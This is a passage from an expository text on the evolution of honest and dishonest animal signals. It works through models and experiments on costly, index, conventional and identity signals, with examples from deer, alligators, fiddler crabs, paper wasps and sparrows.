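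Doubling the cost of faking to 8 does not reduce the number of fakers who signal, because receivers are still indifferent only when that number is 20. Instead, the acceptance rate rises to 80%, and most of the gain goes to the true bearers, whose net benefit rises from 3 to 7. Faking stops only when the cost passes 10. In this kind of equilibrium, the number of fakes is therefore a poor guide to how hard the signal is to fake, and the receivers' willingness to trust it is a better one.

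Partly honest signalling still depends on unequal costs, because true bearers would gain nothing by signalling if it also cost them 4. But the difference in cost can be much smaller than complete honesty requires, which is one reason Kane and Zollman consider partly honest equilibria more likely to evolve. There is some evidence that people reach them too. Számadó and colleagues cite a 2020 laboratory experiment by Rubin and others in which partly informative signalling developed between players with conflicting interests.

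Signals can also be partly honest because they are coarse. Bergstrom and Lachmann show in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap* that honest, cost-free signals are possible in the Sir Philip Sidney game under very general conditions. They also show that everyone does better with these signals than with the costly ones studied earlier.

For example, suppose the parent again loses 0.2 by giving up its food, and its relatedness to its chick is 0.5. A chick's need, the fitness it loses by going unfed, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and begging is free. The chick counts half of the parent's loss as its own, so it wants the food only if its need is above 0.1. The parent would like to feed it only if its need is above 0.4. If chicks beg whenever they want the food, the average need is 0.55 among those that beg and 0.05 among those that stay silent, so the parent does best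 to feed every chick that begs and no others. It wastes some food on chicks with needs between 0.1 and 0.4, but still does better than by feeding every chick or none.

This arrangement relies on the chick's interest in its parent's welfare. An unrelated chick would beg however little it needed the food.

### Why faking might cost more

Honesty requires faking to be a worse option than honest signalling, but this condition does not explain why it so often is. Fromhage and Jonathan Henshaw offer an explanation for sexual signals without assuming the difference. They treat a male's quality as a budget, which he divides between attracting mates and staying alive. Growing another eyespot may take the same amount of resources for every peacock, but that amount is a larger share of a low-quality male's budget.

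As in Grafen's model, a male's fitness is his mating success multiplied by his survival. Spending heavily on one and very little on the other is therefore inefficient, and a male with a bigger budget usually does best to spend more on both. Fromhage and Henshaw compare the resulting signal to one pan of a balance whose other pan is hidden. Anyone who knows that the pans balance can work out the total weight from the visible one.

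One of their examples shows that the result depends on whether mating success and survival are added or multiplied. If a male puts *u* into his signal, his mating success is 1.5*u* − 0.7*u*², and his survival equals whatever is left of his budget. If fitness were the sum of the two, every male with a large enough budget would put about 0.36 into his signal, because anything beyond that would add more to his fitness if it went to survival, so good and mediocre males would look the same. If fitness is the product, males with budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 do best to put in about 0.23, 0.43 and 0.69.

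Honesty can fail in this model if investment in survival brings strongly accelerating returns. The best males may then put so much into survival that their signals are smaller than those of worse males. Fromhage and Henshaw think such returns are unlikely when the investment raises a male's chance of surviving to breed, which cannot exceed 1 and probably gets harder to raise as it approaches that limit. They are less sure when the investment lengthens his breeding life, which has no such limit. They did not model how female preferences evolve, so their result concerns only what males would do if females already preferred bigger signals.

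The explanation does not extend easily to identity, since an impostor may have as large a budget as anyone else.

### Costs or trade-offs?

In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó and colleagues propose replacing both the handicap principle and "costly signalling" with signalling trade-off theory. In a trade-off, more of one component of fitness means less of another. This need not involve anything one would naturally call a cost. In Grafen's formula, for example, survival and mating success both contribute positively to fitness, and signalling exchanges some of one for some of the other, so describing only the cost leaves out the gain.

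Számadó and colleagues propose that signals can be honest despite conflicting interests if the trade-off signallers face depends on their condition. Good signallers get a larger return in fitness from the same investment. If everyone got the same return, everyone would do best to signal at the same strength. The researchers count unequal costs and unequal benefits as condition-dependent trade-offs, and they argue that physical constraints and punishment involve them too. They predict that every honest communication system with a conflict of interest will have such a trade-off.

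That prediction would be hard to refute. Honest signalling under a conflict of interest requires some difference between true bearers and fakers, and calling that difference a condition-dependent trade-off does not identify it. The paper allows that the trade-off may be obscure, as in gossip. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to name the trade-off in a particular species beforehand and then remove or reverse it.

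Others see no need to replace the term "costly signalling". Számadó and colleagues quote a 2014 paper in which Biernaskie and others treat the *potential* cost of faking as the essential idea of costly signalling, whether or not honest signallers bear any cost. Economists use the phrase for any model in which a signaller's payoff includes a cost term. Fromhage and Henshaw also keep the phrase, although they want to retire "handicap" and agree that only dishonesty has to be costly. In *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, the anthropologist Lee Cronk instead writes of "hard-to-fake" signals, and notes that some honest signals are not costly and that some of the costs signallers bear do not contribute to honesty.

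These writers could all accept every row of the first table, so their disagreement is mainly about words. Zahavi, however, held that honest signallers must bear a cost, which the second and third rows contradict. Definitions can't settle how often honest animals do bear a cost in nature.

Számadó and colleagues argue that they are not quibbling, because the language of cost led researchers to spend years measuring how much energy honest animals use when they should have been comparing what different animals would gain and lose by signalling more strongly. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "costly", but a weaker reason to reject the work of people who already use it to mean the cost of cheating.

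### When faking costs no more

If honesty depends on a difference between true bearers and fakers, deception should occur where that difference disappears. Számadó and colleagues consider this prediction an advantage of their theory, because Zahavi held that signals should be cheat-proof and said little about cheats.

The difference can disappear when the signaller is dying. A sick male who will not survive the season loses almost nothing by signalling strongly, so he may do best to court as vigorously as a healthy male. Fromhage and Henshaw mention studies in which male fruit flies with parasites courted more and hungry male sticklebacks showed brighter breeding colours. Many studies support this idea of a final effort, but others do not, and at least one model suggests that it benefits the male only when death is very close.

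In other cases, faking a signal never cost more than producing it honestly. An edible butterfly may be able to grow the wing pattern of a poisonous species at the same cost as the poisonous species does. Likewise, males of some species can pass as females, if the female form costs a male no more than it costs a female. Számadó and colleagues predict that dishonest signals will generally be just as costly as honest ones. If they are right, a predator could not assume that a costly wing pattern is more reliable than a less costly one, because both the edible and the poisonous butterfly would bear the same cost.

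## Index signals

A signal can stay honest without a penalty for faking if fakers cannot produce it. John Maynard Smith and the biologist David Harper called such a signal an index, defined in their book *Animal Signals* (2003) as a signal whose strength depends causally on the quality it shows. The spider's web-shaking, for example, is an index of its weight. Engineers use a similar physical link when they have a computer prove its identity with a secret locked inside one of its chips.

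An index can look just like a handicap, because in both cases strong animals signal strongly and weak ones do not. But the two would respond differently if acceptance became more valuable. A handicap that makes fakers lose 12 units of benefit stays honest while acceptance is worth 10, but not if it comes to be worth 15. With an index, weak animals go on signalling weakly however large the reward. Strong animals may also lose very little by giving an index, since its honesty does not depend on anyone losing anything.

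### How a longer vocal tract changes a call

Much of the research on indices concerns calls that reveal body size. A mammal's call starts in the larynx, where air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate. The rate of vibration is the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. The vibration also produces many higher frequencies, and all of them travel through the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nose). The air in the tract resonates at certain frequencies, called formants, which come out louder than the rest.

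Fitch, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations*, explain how formants depend on the length of the tract. The simplest model is an even tube, closed at the larynx and open at the mouth. Air cannot move back and forth at the closed end, but moves most freely at the open end. A standing wave meets both conditions only if the tube holds a quarter of a wavelength, or three quarters, or five quarters, and so on. In a tube of length *L*, the possible wavelengths are therefore 4*L*, 4*L*/3, 4*L*/5 and so on. Dividing the speed of sound, *c*, by each wavelength gives the formants:

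*F*₁ = *c*/4*L*, *F*₂ = 3*c*/4*L*, *F*₃ = 5*c*/4*L*, …

Sound travels at about 350 metres per second in warm, humid air. A 40-centimetre tube has its first three formants at about 219, 656 and 1,094 hertz, and a 60-centimetre tube has them at about 146, 438 and 729 hertz. The longer tube's formants are lower and closer together (292 hertz apart instead of 438). An animal that can hear this spacing can in principle judge the length of the caller's vocal tract, whatever the pitch of the call.

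Researchers can check that pitch and formants have separate sources by having an animal breathe a mixture of helium and oxygen. Sound travels faster in the mixture than in air, so the formants rise, but the vocal folds vibrate at the same rate.

Bones limit the length of the vocal tract, so it tends to grow in proportion to the rest of the body. Vocal folds are soft tissue with more room to grow, which may be why a small animal can have a deep voice.

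### Measured links between voice and size

Reby and McComb, in *Anatomical constraints generate honesty* (2003), analysed a large collection of roars from free-ranging red deer stags. Young stags had higher-pitched roars than adults, but heavier adults did not have lower-pitched roars than lighter ones. Formants were more informative, because heavier and older stags reached lower formants during their roars. Stags with lower formants also tended to have much greater reproductive success.

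Alligators bellow, and larger alligators reliably win fights against smaller ones. *Formants provide honest acoustic cues to body size in American alligators* (Reber, Janisch and colleagues, 2017) reports recordings of 43 captive adults, with head length as the measure of size. The rank correlation between head length and the spacing of the first two formants was −0.87 for the 37 animals that bellowed in water and −0.92 for the 35 that bellowed on land. (At −1, a longer head would always mean closer formants.) The fundamental frequency had almost no correlation with size (−0.03).

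These correlations are so strong partly because the sampled animals ranged from 2 to nearly 4 metres long, and males are much larger than females. Within each sex, the correlations were between −0.74 and −0.82. Formant spacing is therefore probably less useful to a male judging a rival of similar size than to a female, who accepts only males larger than herself.

The simple tube model was roughly right for the alligators. With head length as the tube length, the first formant was on average 4.8% higher than predicted in water and 8.1% lower on land. But the second formant was higher on land, so the spacing changed when the same animal left the water. A listener judging size by the spacing would have to allow for whether the caller was in water or on land.

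Songbirds seemed to be an exception, since researchers had found only one species in which larger males sang at a lower pitch. Hall, Kingma and Peters (2013), in *Male Songbird Indicates Body Size with Low-Pitched Advertising Songs*, suspected that averaging had hidden the link, because small size may stop a bird from singing very low while large males can still sing high. In Australia, they played the calls of a predator and a cuckoo to male purple-crowned fairy-wrens, which respond with short trills, and recorded 417 trills from 45 males. They used the length of a leg bone as the measure of each male's size.

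The average pitch of a male fairy-wren's trills had no clear relationship with his size. But three of the five common types of trill were low-pitched, and in those, pitch was 0.58 kilohertz lower for each extra millimetre of leg bone. This is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.68, based on only 15 males. It does not prove that small males cannot sing lower. Hall and colleagues point out that stress early in life might stunt both a bird's body and its vocal organs, which would produce the same pattern even if size itself set no limit.

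Correlations like these show that a call contains information about size, but not that other animals use it. Nicholas Davies and Tim Halliday tested whether common toads do in *Deep croaks and fighting assessment in toads* (1978). A male toad clings to a female's back until she spawns, and other males try to wrestle him off. Larger males have deeper croaks, so pitch is a useful guide to size in toads, unlike in stags. Davies and Halliday silenced the defending males and played deep or high-pitched croaks through a loudspeaker when a rival attacked. Rivals attacked less when they heard deep croaks. They also attacked large defenders less than small ones, whichever croak was playing, so they must have had other ways of judging size too.

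Reby, McComb and colleagues (2005) ran a similar test in *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intrasexual agonistic interactions*, using roars with only the formants altered. When the formants suggested a larger caller, stags paid more attention, roared back more often and stretched their own vocal tracts further. According to Fitch and colleagues, females ready to mate also prefer roars with the formants of larger stags.

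In both experiments, the researchers faked an index. A loudspeaker smaller than a stag can play a large stag's roar because it does not need a long throat to produce low formants. The physical constraint applies only to callers that make the sound with their own bodies.

### Lowered larynxes and regrown claws

Red deer stags have evolved a way to sound larger. A stag's larynx rests about halfway down his neck, much lower than in most mammals, and he pulls it down towards his breastbone when he roars. This lengthens his vocal tract and lowers his formants.

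Suppose two stags would have vocal tracts of 40 and 44 centimetres if their larynxes were high in the throat, giving formants 438 and 398 hertz apart. If both lengthen their tracts by half, the spacing falls to 292 and 265 hertz. The closer spacing makes each stag sound much larger than an ordinary mammal of his size, but the larger stag's formants are still 9% closer together than his rival's. The first stags to lower their larynxes could have fooled their rivals. Once every stag lowered his larynx as far as he could, none gained an advantage, but a stag that stopped would have sounded much smaller than the others.

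Reby and McComb attribute the roar's honesty to a limit on how far the larynx can drop. *Roaring High and Low*, a study of Iberian stags, notes that formant spacing when the vocal tract is fully extended still honestly indicates body size in Scottish red deer. Similar exaggeration is widespread. Fitch and colleagues mention the lowered larynxes of lions and koalas and the elongated windpipes of more than sixty bird species, which they think probably evolved to make the caller sound larger.

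The laws of physics link formants to vocal tract length, but the link between that length and body size depends only on anatomy, which can evolve. Formants can therefore be an honest signal of body size within a species but misleading when used to compare species.

In fiddler crabs, the link between a claw's size and its strength as a weapon fails for only some males. A male has one enormous claw, which he uses to attract females and to threaten and fight other males. If he loses it, he can grow another. Backwell, Christy and colleagues (2000), in *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab*, found that the new claws are lighter and make weaker weapons, but still deter opponents.

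Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell, in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, measured the size and strength of male fiddler crabs' claws and how well the males resisted being pulled from a tunnel. TerraDaily's *Fiddler Crabs Reveal Honesty Is Not Always The Best Policy* reports that the size of an original claw predicted both abilities well, but the size of a regrown claw predicted neither. Other males cannot tell the two kinds of claw apart.

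*Building a dishonest signal*, a study of another fiddler crab species, helps explain the weakness. A regrown claw contains less muscle than an original claw of the same size and produces less force from the same amount of muscle. Males with regrown claws do as well as other males if a contest stops at display but are at a disadvantage if it turns into a fight.

In fiddler crabs, claw size is less closely tied to strength than formants are to vocal tract length. *Evolutionary variation in the mechanics of fiddler crab claws* points out that a claw for waving should be large and light, while a claw for fighting should be short and heavy, with thick walls and plenty of muscle. Across species, claws that are large or long for their weight tend to produce less force, although an unmeasured difference between species might explain this.

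*Fiddler Crabs Use Dishonesty to Deter Rivals* reports that about 7% of males in Lailvaux and colleagues' study population had regrown claws. A rival that assumed every large claw was original would be right about 93% of the time, so claw size could still be an honest signal in the population as a whole. In some other populations, up to 45% of males have regrown claws, so the same assumption could be right as little as 55% of the time.

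### "Cannot fake" or "would lose by faking"?

Számadó and colleagues object that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to tell whether an animal is unable to fake a signal or would merely lose by faking it. They say the supposed constraints remain untested, and suggest that the stag's roar may instead be honest because of the trade-offs their own theory describes.

The relationship between tube length and resonance is well established, but the limit on how far a stag can lower his larynx is untested. If he could strain it a little further at the risk of injury, he could fake the roar but would have good reason not to. Observing that stags stop at a certain point does not show whether they are unable to go further or are avoiding injury.

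Számadó and colleagues also argue that a constraint itself needs an evolutionary explanation. Anatomy may explain why a particular stag cannot sound bigger, but not how the constraint arose or why selection has not removed it. For example, before the lowered larynx evolved, an observer could have correctly said that no living stag was able to produce such low formants, although their descendants later did.

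This is a serious objection to treating indices as a complete explanation of honesty, but it matters less to the animals. A stag deciding whether to fight this autumn needs to know what his rival can do now, and a constraint that lasts for the rival's lifetime is enough to make the roar reliable.

In *The Handicap Principle Is an Artifact* (2015), Simon Huttegger, Justin Bruner and Kevin Zollman argue that the sharp division between fakeable signals and indices is an artefact of existing models, and that real signals fall on a spectrum.

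Suppose that acceptance is worth 10 to a faker, and that an attempt to fake the signal costs the same whether it succeeds or fails. If every attempt succeeds, an attempt must cost more than 10 to deter fakers. If half succeed, it must cost more than 5, and if one in ten succeeds, more than 1. If none succeed, any cost is enough. The harder a signal is to fake, the smaller the cost needed to deter faking. On this view, asking whether a signal is an index or a handicap is often less useful than asking how often faking would work and what it would cost.

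### From cues to handicaps

*A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) also replaces the division with a scale, but starts from how signals originate. Suppose that high-quality birds fly best with slightly longer tails than low-quality birds. Females can then use tail length as a cue to quality. Once they do, males benefit from growing tails longer than is best for flight, and the cue becomes a signal.

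In the model, each male has a tail length *n* that would be best for him if females ignored tails. This natural optimum increases by β for each extra unit of quality. If the model's other two parameters, which measure the strength of female preference and the tolerance for departures from *n*, are both set to 1, a male's fitness is

*w* = exp(*p* − ½(*a* − *n*)²),

where *a* is his actual tail length and *p* is the quality that females infer from it.

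Signalling is stable when a male would gain exactly as much from a slightly longer tail as he would lose. In the exponent, the loss per extra unit of tail is *a* − *n*, the amount by which he already exaggerates, and the gain is the extra quality females would infer. Well above the lowest quality, actual tails lengthen at almost the same rate as natural optima, by β per unit of quality, so females take an extra unit of tail to mean 1/β extra units of quality. Exaggeration therefore rises from zero in the lowest-quality male towards 1/β as quality increases.

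The formula also gives the effects on fitness. The third column below shows how much of a high-quality male's fitness remains after the harm from exaggerating, if females' opinion of him is held constant. The last column shows the fitness of a male one unit lower in quality if he copied that male's tail, as a percentage of his fitness if he signalled honestly.

| Slope β | Exaggeration | Honest male's remaining fitness | Faker's fitness |
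|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 14% |

When the naturally optimal tail length varies little with male quality (a shallow slope), a mediocre male could copy a slightly better one without moving much further from his own optimum, so good males have to exaggerate a great deal to stand out. When it varies a lot (a steep slope), copying would give a mediocre male a tail that suits him very badly, so good males barely need to exaggerate and honest signalling does them little harm.

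At the steep end of the scale, the signal has almost no cost and is nearly the same as the original cue. Biernaskie and colleagues think that index-like signals can occur anywhere on the scale, not only at this end. They argue that selection favours a causal link between quality and signal because the link saves low-quality animals from the cost of signalling dishonestly. An earlier model by the biologist Luke Holman instead predicted a range from costly handicaps to low-cost indices.

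That argument could also explain why constraints evolve. A male whose body automatically matched his ornament to his condition would avoid harmful exaggeration. His anatomy could then explain why he does not fake the signal during his lifetime, and the harm faking would do him explains why selection preserved that anatomy. The argument is less convincing for the stag's larynx, where selection appears to have favoured exaggeration until something stopped it.

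In the model, signals are honest because good and bad signallers differ in one respect, their natural optima. A robber bee and the bees she robs presumably have much the same natural optimum, so the model does not explain honest colony odours.

The model also assumes that females perceive tails perfectly. If the original cue were weak, real females might make so many mistakes that they would not benefit from choosing by it, and the most extravagant ornaments would be less likely to evolve than in the model.

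Biernaskie and colleagues propose that the barn swallow's modest tail began as a strong cue to quality and the peacock's train as a weak one. An earlier experiment on barn swallows offers some support for the first claim, suggesting that the tail length best for flight would alone give females almost all the information they need about a male's quality. A proper test would measure the natural optimum separately from the exaggeration in many species and check whether species with steeper slopes exaggerate less.

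## Cheap signals enforced by other animals

A stag's roar depends on the length of his throat, but a few spots of dark pigment have no such connection with fighting ability. Biologists call an arbitrary signal that is easy to produce *conventional* if it stays honest because of how other animals treat those that misuse it. The usual examples are badges of status, patches of colour that indicate how dominant an animal is. Tibbetts and Sheehan (2011), in *Facial Patterns are a Conventional Signal of Agonistic Ability in Polistes exclamans*, note that conventional signals are more controversial than other signals of fighting ability because nothing physical or physiological ties them to that ability. A weak animal could presumably grow the badge of a strong one, so biologists need to explain why it doesn't.

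### Enquist's argument

The zoologist Magnus Enquist proposed in 1985 that the risk of fighting a stronger animal can keep signals of strength honest. A weak animal that claims to be strong can scare off other weak animals, but it will lose if a strong one fights it.

In a simplified version of his game, two animals want the same item, which is worth 10 to either. Each is strong or weak and first gives one of two free signals, "strong" or "weak". An animal that has signalled "weak" retreats from one that has signalled "strong". If both give the same signal, they fight. Two equally matched animals each win half the time and lose 3 through effort and injury, so the fight is worth 2 to each of them. A weak animal that fights a strong one is always beaten and loses 12 through injury.

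| Weak animal's signal | Result against a weak rival | Result against a strong rival | Average if half of rivals are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weak" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "Strong" | 10 | −12 | −1 |

A weak animal does worse by bluffing here, even though making the signal does not itself harm it. Bluffing would be the better choice if strong rivals were rarer. If only one rival in five were strong, for example, a bluffer would average 5.6 and an honest weak animal 1.6. With these numbers, weak animals do better by signalling honestly only if at least two rivals in five are strong.

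A strong animal in this game fights a bluffer because it wants the item, just as it would fight a rival that really was strong. No animal is trying to punish liars, but the fight still makes a false signal do the bluffer more harm than good, which is the condition for honesty derived earlier.

In *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, Hurd (1997) used a simple model to show that free signals of fighting ability can be evolutionarily stable, and that a signal's cost deters strong animals more easily because they gain less by avoiding a fight. Suppose a strong animal in the game above loses only 1 when it beats a weak one. Scaring off a weak rival then leaves the strong animal 1 better off than fighting would, but leaves a weak bluffer 8 better off. If the badge cost every animal the same to grow, strong animals would be the first to give it up. Hurd concluded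 that a signal can indicate strength through its cost only if it costs strong animals less. Signals with a significant cost could also be stable if they indicated weakness.

### Painted wasps

The best-known experiments on enforcement use the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*. Its queens start nests in spring, alone or in small groups, and the dominant queen in a group lays most of the eggs. The badge of fighting ability mentioned earlier is their facial pattern of black spots on a yellow background. Researchers call the pattern more "broken" if it has more spots or wavier ones.

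Tibbetts and Dale (2004), in *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, staged contests between pairs of wasps that did not know each other. Milius, in *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, reports that Tibbetts used model-aeroplane paint to make some wasps' spots more broken and others' less so, and painted control wasps without changing their natural pattern. Dominant wasps were considerably more aggressive towards subordinates with altered faces than towards subordinate controls. Fights against wasps with altered spots also lasted unusually long.

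A rival that had never seen the wasp before could not have known that her face had changed. Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, suspected that rivals compare a wasp's face with her behavior, so they altered the two separately. They painted some wasps' faces to look like those in the top quarter of the population and repainted others without changing the pattern. They also gave some wasps six doses of a juvenile hormone mimic, which makes wasps behave more dominantly. In each of 81 trials, about 20 for each combination of face and hormone treatment, a treated wasp spent two hours with an untreated stranger of almost the same weight. An observer who did not know the treatments counted mounts, bites and grapples on video.

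| Face | Behaviour | Aggression received | Dominance between the two wasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Normal | Usually settled and stable |
| Stronger | Unchanged | Raised | More likely to switch |
| Unchanged | More dominant | Normal | More likely to remain unsettled |
| Stronger | More dominant | Normal | Usually settled and stable |

Wasps whose faces signalled strength therefore received extra aggression only when they did not behave like strong wasps. Rivals were less likely to submit to wasps that behaved more dominantly than their faces signalled.

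If the treatments had no effect on aggression, differences this large among the four groups would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time. The most important comparison is between wasps with only their faces altered and wasps with both face and behaviour altered. The evidence for that difference is weaker (*p* = 0.035). It comes from about 20 pairs in each group, and the test does not adjust for the number of comparisons, so the experiment is worth repeating with a larger sample.

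Tibbetts and Izzo also had to explain why a wasp would attack a cheat, since selection does not favour punishment that brings the punisher no benefit. They suggest that the aggression is a by-product of self-interest. A wasp whose rival looks strong but behaves weakly keeps fighting to find out how strong the rival is, and she may reach a higher rank than if she had relied on the rival's face. The continued aggression harms the cheat badly, whether or not it is meant as punishment.

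Tibbetts and Izzo argue that the badge is still useful because wasps don't always test their rivals. In brief contests over something of little value, wasps act on the face whether or not it is accurate. In American experiments, for example, they avoided feeding near dead wasps whose faces had been painted with more broken patterns. They challenge rivals when an interaction lasts longer or more is at stake. A cheat might therefore get food this way but have trouble winning a nest.

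These experiments show that wasps with false faces meet resistance, but not that this resistance is why false faces are rare, because a weak wasp may struggle to grow a face that signals strength. *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* reports that wasps carrying a parasitic insect had less broken facial patterns than uninfected wasps. Diet during growth also affects the pattern. The badge may therefore have some physical link to the wasp's condition, even if the pigment takes almost no resources to make.

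### European wasps

*P. dominulus* is native to Europe, but most of the evidence for its badge comes from North America, where it arrived recently. Green, Leadbeater and colleagues (2013), in *Clypeal patterning in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus*, followed wild nests in southern Spain for a whole season. They used genetic tests to identify the mothers of the pupae in 38 groups, which included 252 queens. Within groups, the average correlation between the brokenness of a queen's facial pattern and her number of female pupae was 0.03. The correlation between brokenness and rank was −0.03 among 97 queens, and brokenness did not predict survival among 118 queens. Among wasps with spots, smaller ones had slightly *more* broken patterns.

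Green and colleagues estimated rank from how much time each queen spent away from the nest, which is a rough measure. Body size did not predict rank either, so their study may have been poorly suited to detecting any effect of fighting ability. But the Spanish evidence also includes an earlier experiment, which repeated the feeding test with dead wasps and found no sign that live wasps paid attention to the faces.

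In *Testing the signal value of clypeal black patterning in an Italian population*, Branconi, Baracchi and colleagues (2018) placed odourless wasp lures with different faces beside food and presented them to lone queens defending their nests. The faces made no difference in either situation. In *How does communication evolve?*, however, Sheehan and Jernigan (2024) cite one Italian experiment in which queens on their nests were less likely to challenge odourless dead wasps with the strongest faces than those with weaker ones.

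The badge may work in some populations and not in others. Sheehan and Jernigan report that about 80% of the wasps in the North American populations studied have black facial marks, compared with about 40% of queens in Italy and 20% in Spain. When researchers reared Spanish pupae in cooler conditions, the adults had much more broken facial patterns, but brokenness was unrelated to body size. A rival would learn little about its opponent from a pattern that depended mostly on rearing temperature.

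Tibbetts and colleagues (2015) found that wild wasps with stronger signals had larger nests, survived harsh winters more often and reached higher ranks. That is the opposite of the Spanish result. However, Elizabeth Tibbetts took part in all the North American experiments described here, while other researchers did most of the European work, so it is hard to separate differences between wasps from differences between research groups. It would help if each group ran the same protocol on both continents.

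### The house sparrow's bib

The black bib on a male house sparrow's throat and chest was the textbook example of a badge of status. Many small studies suggested that males with larger bibs were dominant. *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* (Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2018) combined 13 published studies with six unpublished data sets. For seven of the published studies, it used the original data, analysed in a consistent way.

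The average effect was 0.23 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.45), which at this size is close to an ordinary correlation. A correlation of 0.23 would explain only about 5% of the variation in rank. Counting two unreported results as zero lowered the average to 0.20. Published results averaged about 0.4 and unpublished ones −0.09. Published effects also shrank over the years.

The intervals are wide enough to include a moderate link, and the average may hide differences between populations. Some of the unpublished data had never been tested for a link between bib and rank, so disappointing results can't explain why all of it went unpublished. Still, researchers who relied on the published studies would have thought the bib much more informative than it appears to be.

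The meta-analysis did not examine whether sparrows attack males with bibs too large for their rank. But enforcement is supposed to explain why a badge is reliable, and if bib size is a poor guide to rank, there is little reliability to explain.

### When bluffing persists

Dashtbali, Long and Henshaw (2024), in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, modelled contests in which animals can test each other without a full fight. Two males competing for a female first display from a distance. If both continue, they make physical contact, which slightly lowers their fitness but gives them a better idea of each other's strength. If both continue again, they fight, and the loser is injured. A male who backs down while his rival continues loses the female.

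Each male has a body size *B* and a signal *S*. His rival perceives his fighting ability as (1 + *S*) · *B*. If the signal is honest, like a horn used in fights, this is also his real ability. If it is dishonest, like raised fur, his real ability is only *B*. For example, a bluffer with *B* = 1.5 and *S* = 0.2 seems to have an ability of 1.8 and might scare off a stronger rival whose real ability is 1.7.

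Dishonest signals evolved to be much larger than they would have been without contests, but smaller than honest ones, which also help to win fights. Rivals could not protect themselves by ignoring the display because they perceived size and signal together, so they would also have lost useful information about size.

Bluffing was greatest when most contests ended at the display stage. As fights became more dangerous, bluffing at first increased. When losing a fight did little harm, males that made contact always went on to fight. As the harm increased, males became less willing to make contact, so more contests ended at the display stage and bluffing became more useful. Once losing was harmful enough, males often made contact without going on to fight. This made contact a safer way to test a rival, so males were more willing to try it and bluffing decreased.

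The simplified version of Enquist's game has a similar limit. If a fight between equals lowered each animal's payoff by 6 instead of 3, the fight would be worth −1 to each. A strong animal would then do better to leave than to challenge a rival that claimed to be strong, so the threat of a fight would no longer deter false claims.

Dashtbali and colleagues decided in advance whether the signal was honest, so their model shows how large a bluff can become but not whether honesty would evolve. They also assumed that honest and dishonest signals were equally costly. If raising fur is less costly than growing horns, males might invest more in bluffing than the model predicts.

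### What enforcement requires

Other animals must be able to test the claim. This can be difficult with badges of status, which should be most useful in large, changing groups where animals cannot get to know each other individually. Two rivals in such a group may meet only once, and in that case the test has to happen during that encounter, as it did with the wasps. Tibbetts and Izzo cite experiments on red-shouldered widowbirds and siskins in which birds with altered badges may have risen in status without being challenged.

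The animals that test signals must also gain from testing. Suppose testing a badge lowers an animal's fitness by 1 unit and exposing a bluff raises it by 10. If that is the only reward, testing is worthwhile only when more than one badge in ten is false, so animals would stop testing before the last cheats had disappeared. Enquist's strong animals avoid this problem because they are fighting for the item anyway. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* instead uses a model, inspired by the wasps, which assumes that individuals are willing to punish those who have deceived them. Signals in the model become reliable if the punishment is harsh enough, and otherwise some deception persists.

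Finally, the cheat must be unable to escape the consequences. If a bluffer in Enquist's game could run away from a strong rival and lose 2 instead of 12, it would average 4 by bluffing and only 1 by being honest. A wasp's facial pattern stays the same throughout her adult life, so she cannot discard it after a rival has exposed her, the way a software agent might discard a name with a bad reputation. But a fiddler crab with a weak, regrown claw can wave it at a rival and leave if the rival wants to fight.

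## Identity markers: signatures and passwords

Bluffing wasps and crabs are weaker than they look, but a robber bee may be as strong as the bees she robs, so identity markers need some other protection. Honest signallers also have different interests when a marker shows identity rather than quality. A mediocre peacock gains if a peahen mistakes him for a better one, but a bird that owns a territory usually loses if his neighbours mistake him for another bird, because they tolerate a familiar owner and attack strangers. The owner benefits from any marker that sets him apart, even one that isn't large, bright or difficult to grow.

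### The advantage of being unusual

Dale, Lank and Reeve (2001), in *Signaling Individual Identity versus Quality*, worked out what evolution should do to such a marker. In their model, every bird is either red or yellow, and colour has nothing to do with quality. Each bird interacts with *n* others and loses an amount *c* of fitness for each one that shares its colour, since those are the birds it could be confused with. If a proportion *q* of the population is red, the two fitnesses are

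red: 1 − *cnq*  yellow: 1 − *cn*(1 − *q*).

Suppose *n* is 100, *c* is 0.001 and one bird in ten is red. A red bird then loses 0.01 and a yellow one 0.09, so red spreads. Yellow would spread in the same way if it were the rare colour, and the population settles at half of each. With *s* colours, each settles at a share of 1/*s*. (Rarity helps here because receivers learn who each bird is. If they accept only markers that resemble their own, rarity can be a disadvantage, which is the source of Crozier's paradox.)

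If red feathers put their bearer at an extra disadvantage *a*, the share of red birds at equilibrium falls to (*cn* − *a*)/2*cn*. With the same numbers, a disadvantage of 0.02 reduces the share to 40% and one of 0.08 reduces it to 10%, while at 0.1 red cannot spread at all. A variant with a large disadvantage therefore stays too rare to add much variety, so identity markers should put their bearers at little disadvantage.

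The birds could also have a second trait, a black or white mask. If every red bird had a black mask and every yellow bird a white one, each bird would still look like half of the others. If mask and colour varied independently, there would be four equally common combinations, and each bird would look like only a quarter of the others. Dale and colleagues show that selection keeps the two traits uncorrelated, because birds with an overly common combination are mistaken for others more often. Genes on different chromosomes produce this independence automatically. In the model, selection therefore favours many independent traits, which Dale and colleagues expect to be largely inherited and little affected by diet or health.

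Some birds gain from confusion, such as an intruder that can steal nest material because the resident takes it for a neighbour. If a fraction *f* of birds gain *b* on average from being misidentified, and the rest lose *c*, distinctive markers spread only when *f* is less than *c*/(*b* + *c*). For example, if intruders gain four times as much as the others lose, they must make up less than a fifth of the population. But intruders in the model benefit only from chance resemblance and don't copy particular neighbours, so the model explains why honest birds become distinctive but doesn't show that their markers are hard to fake.

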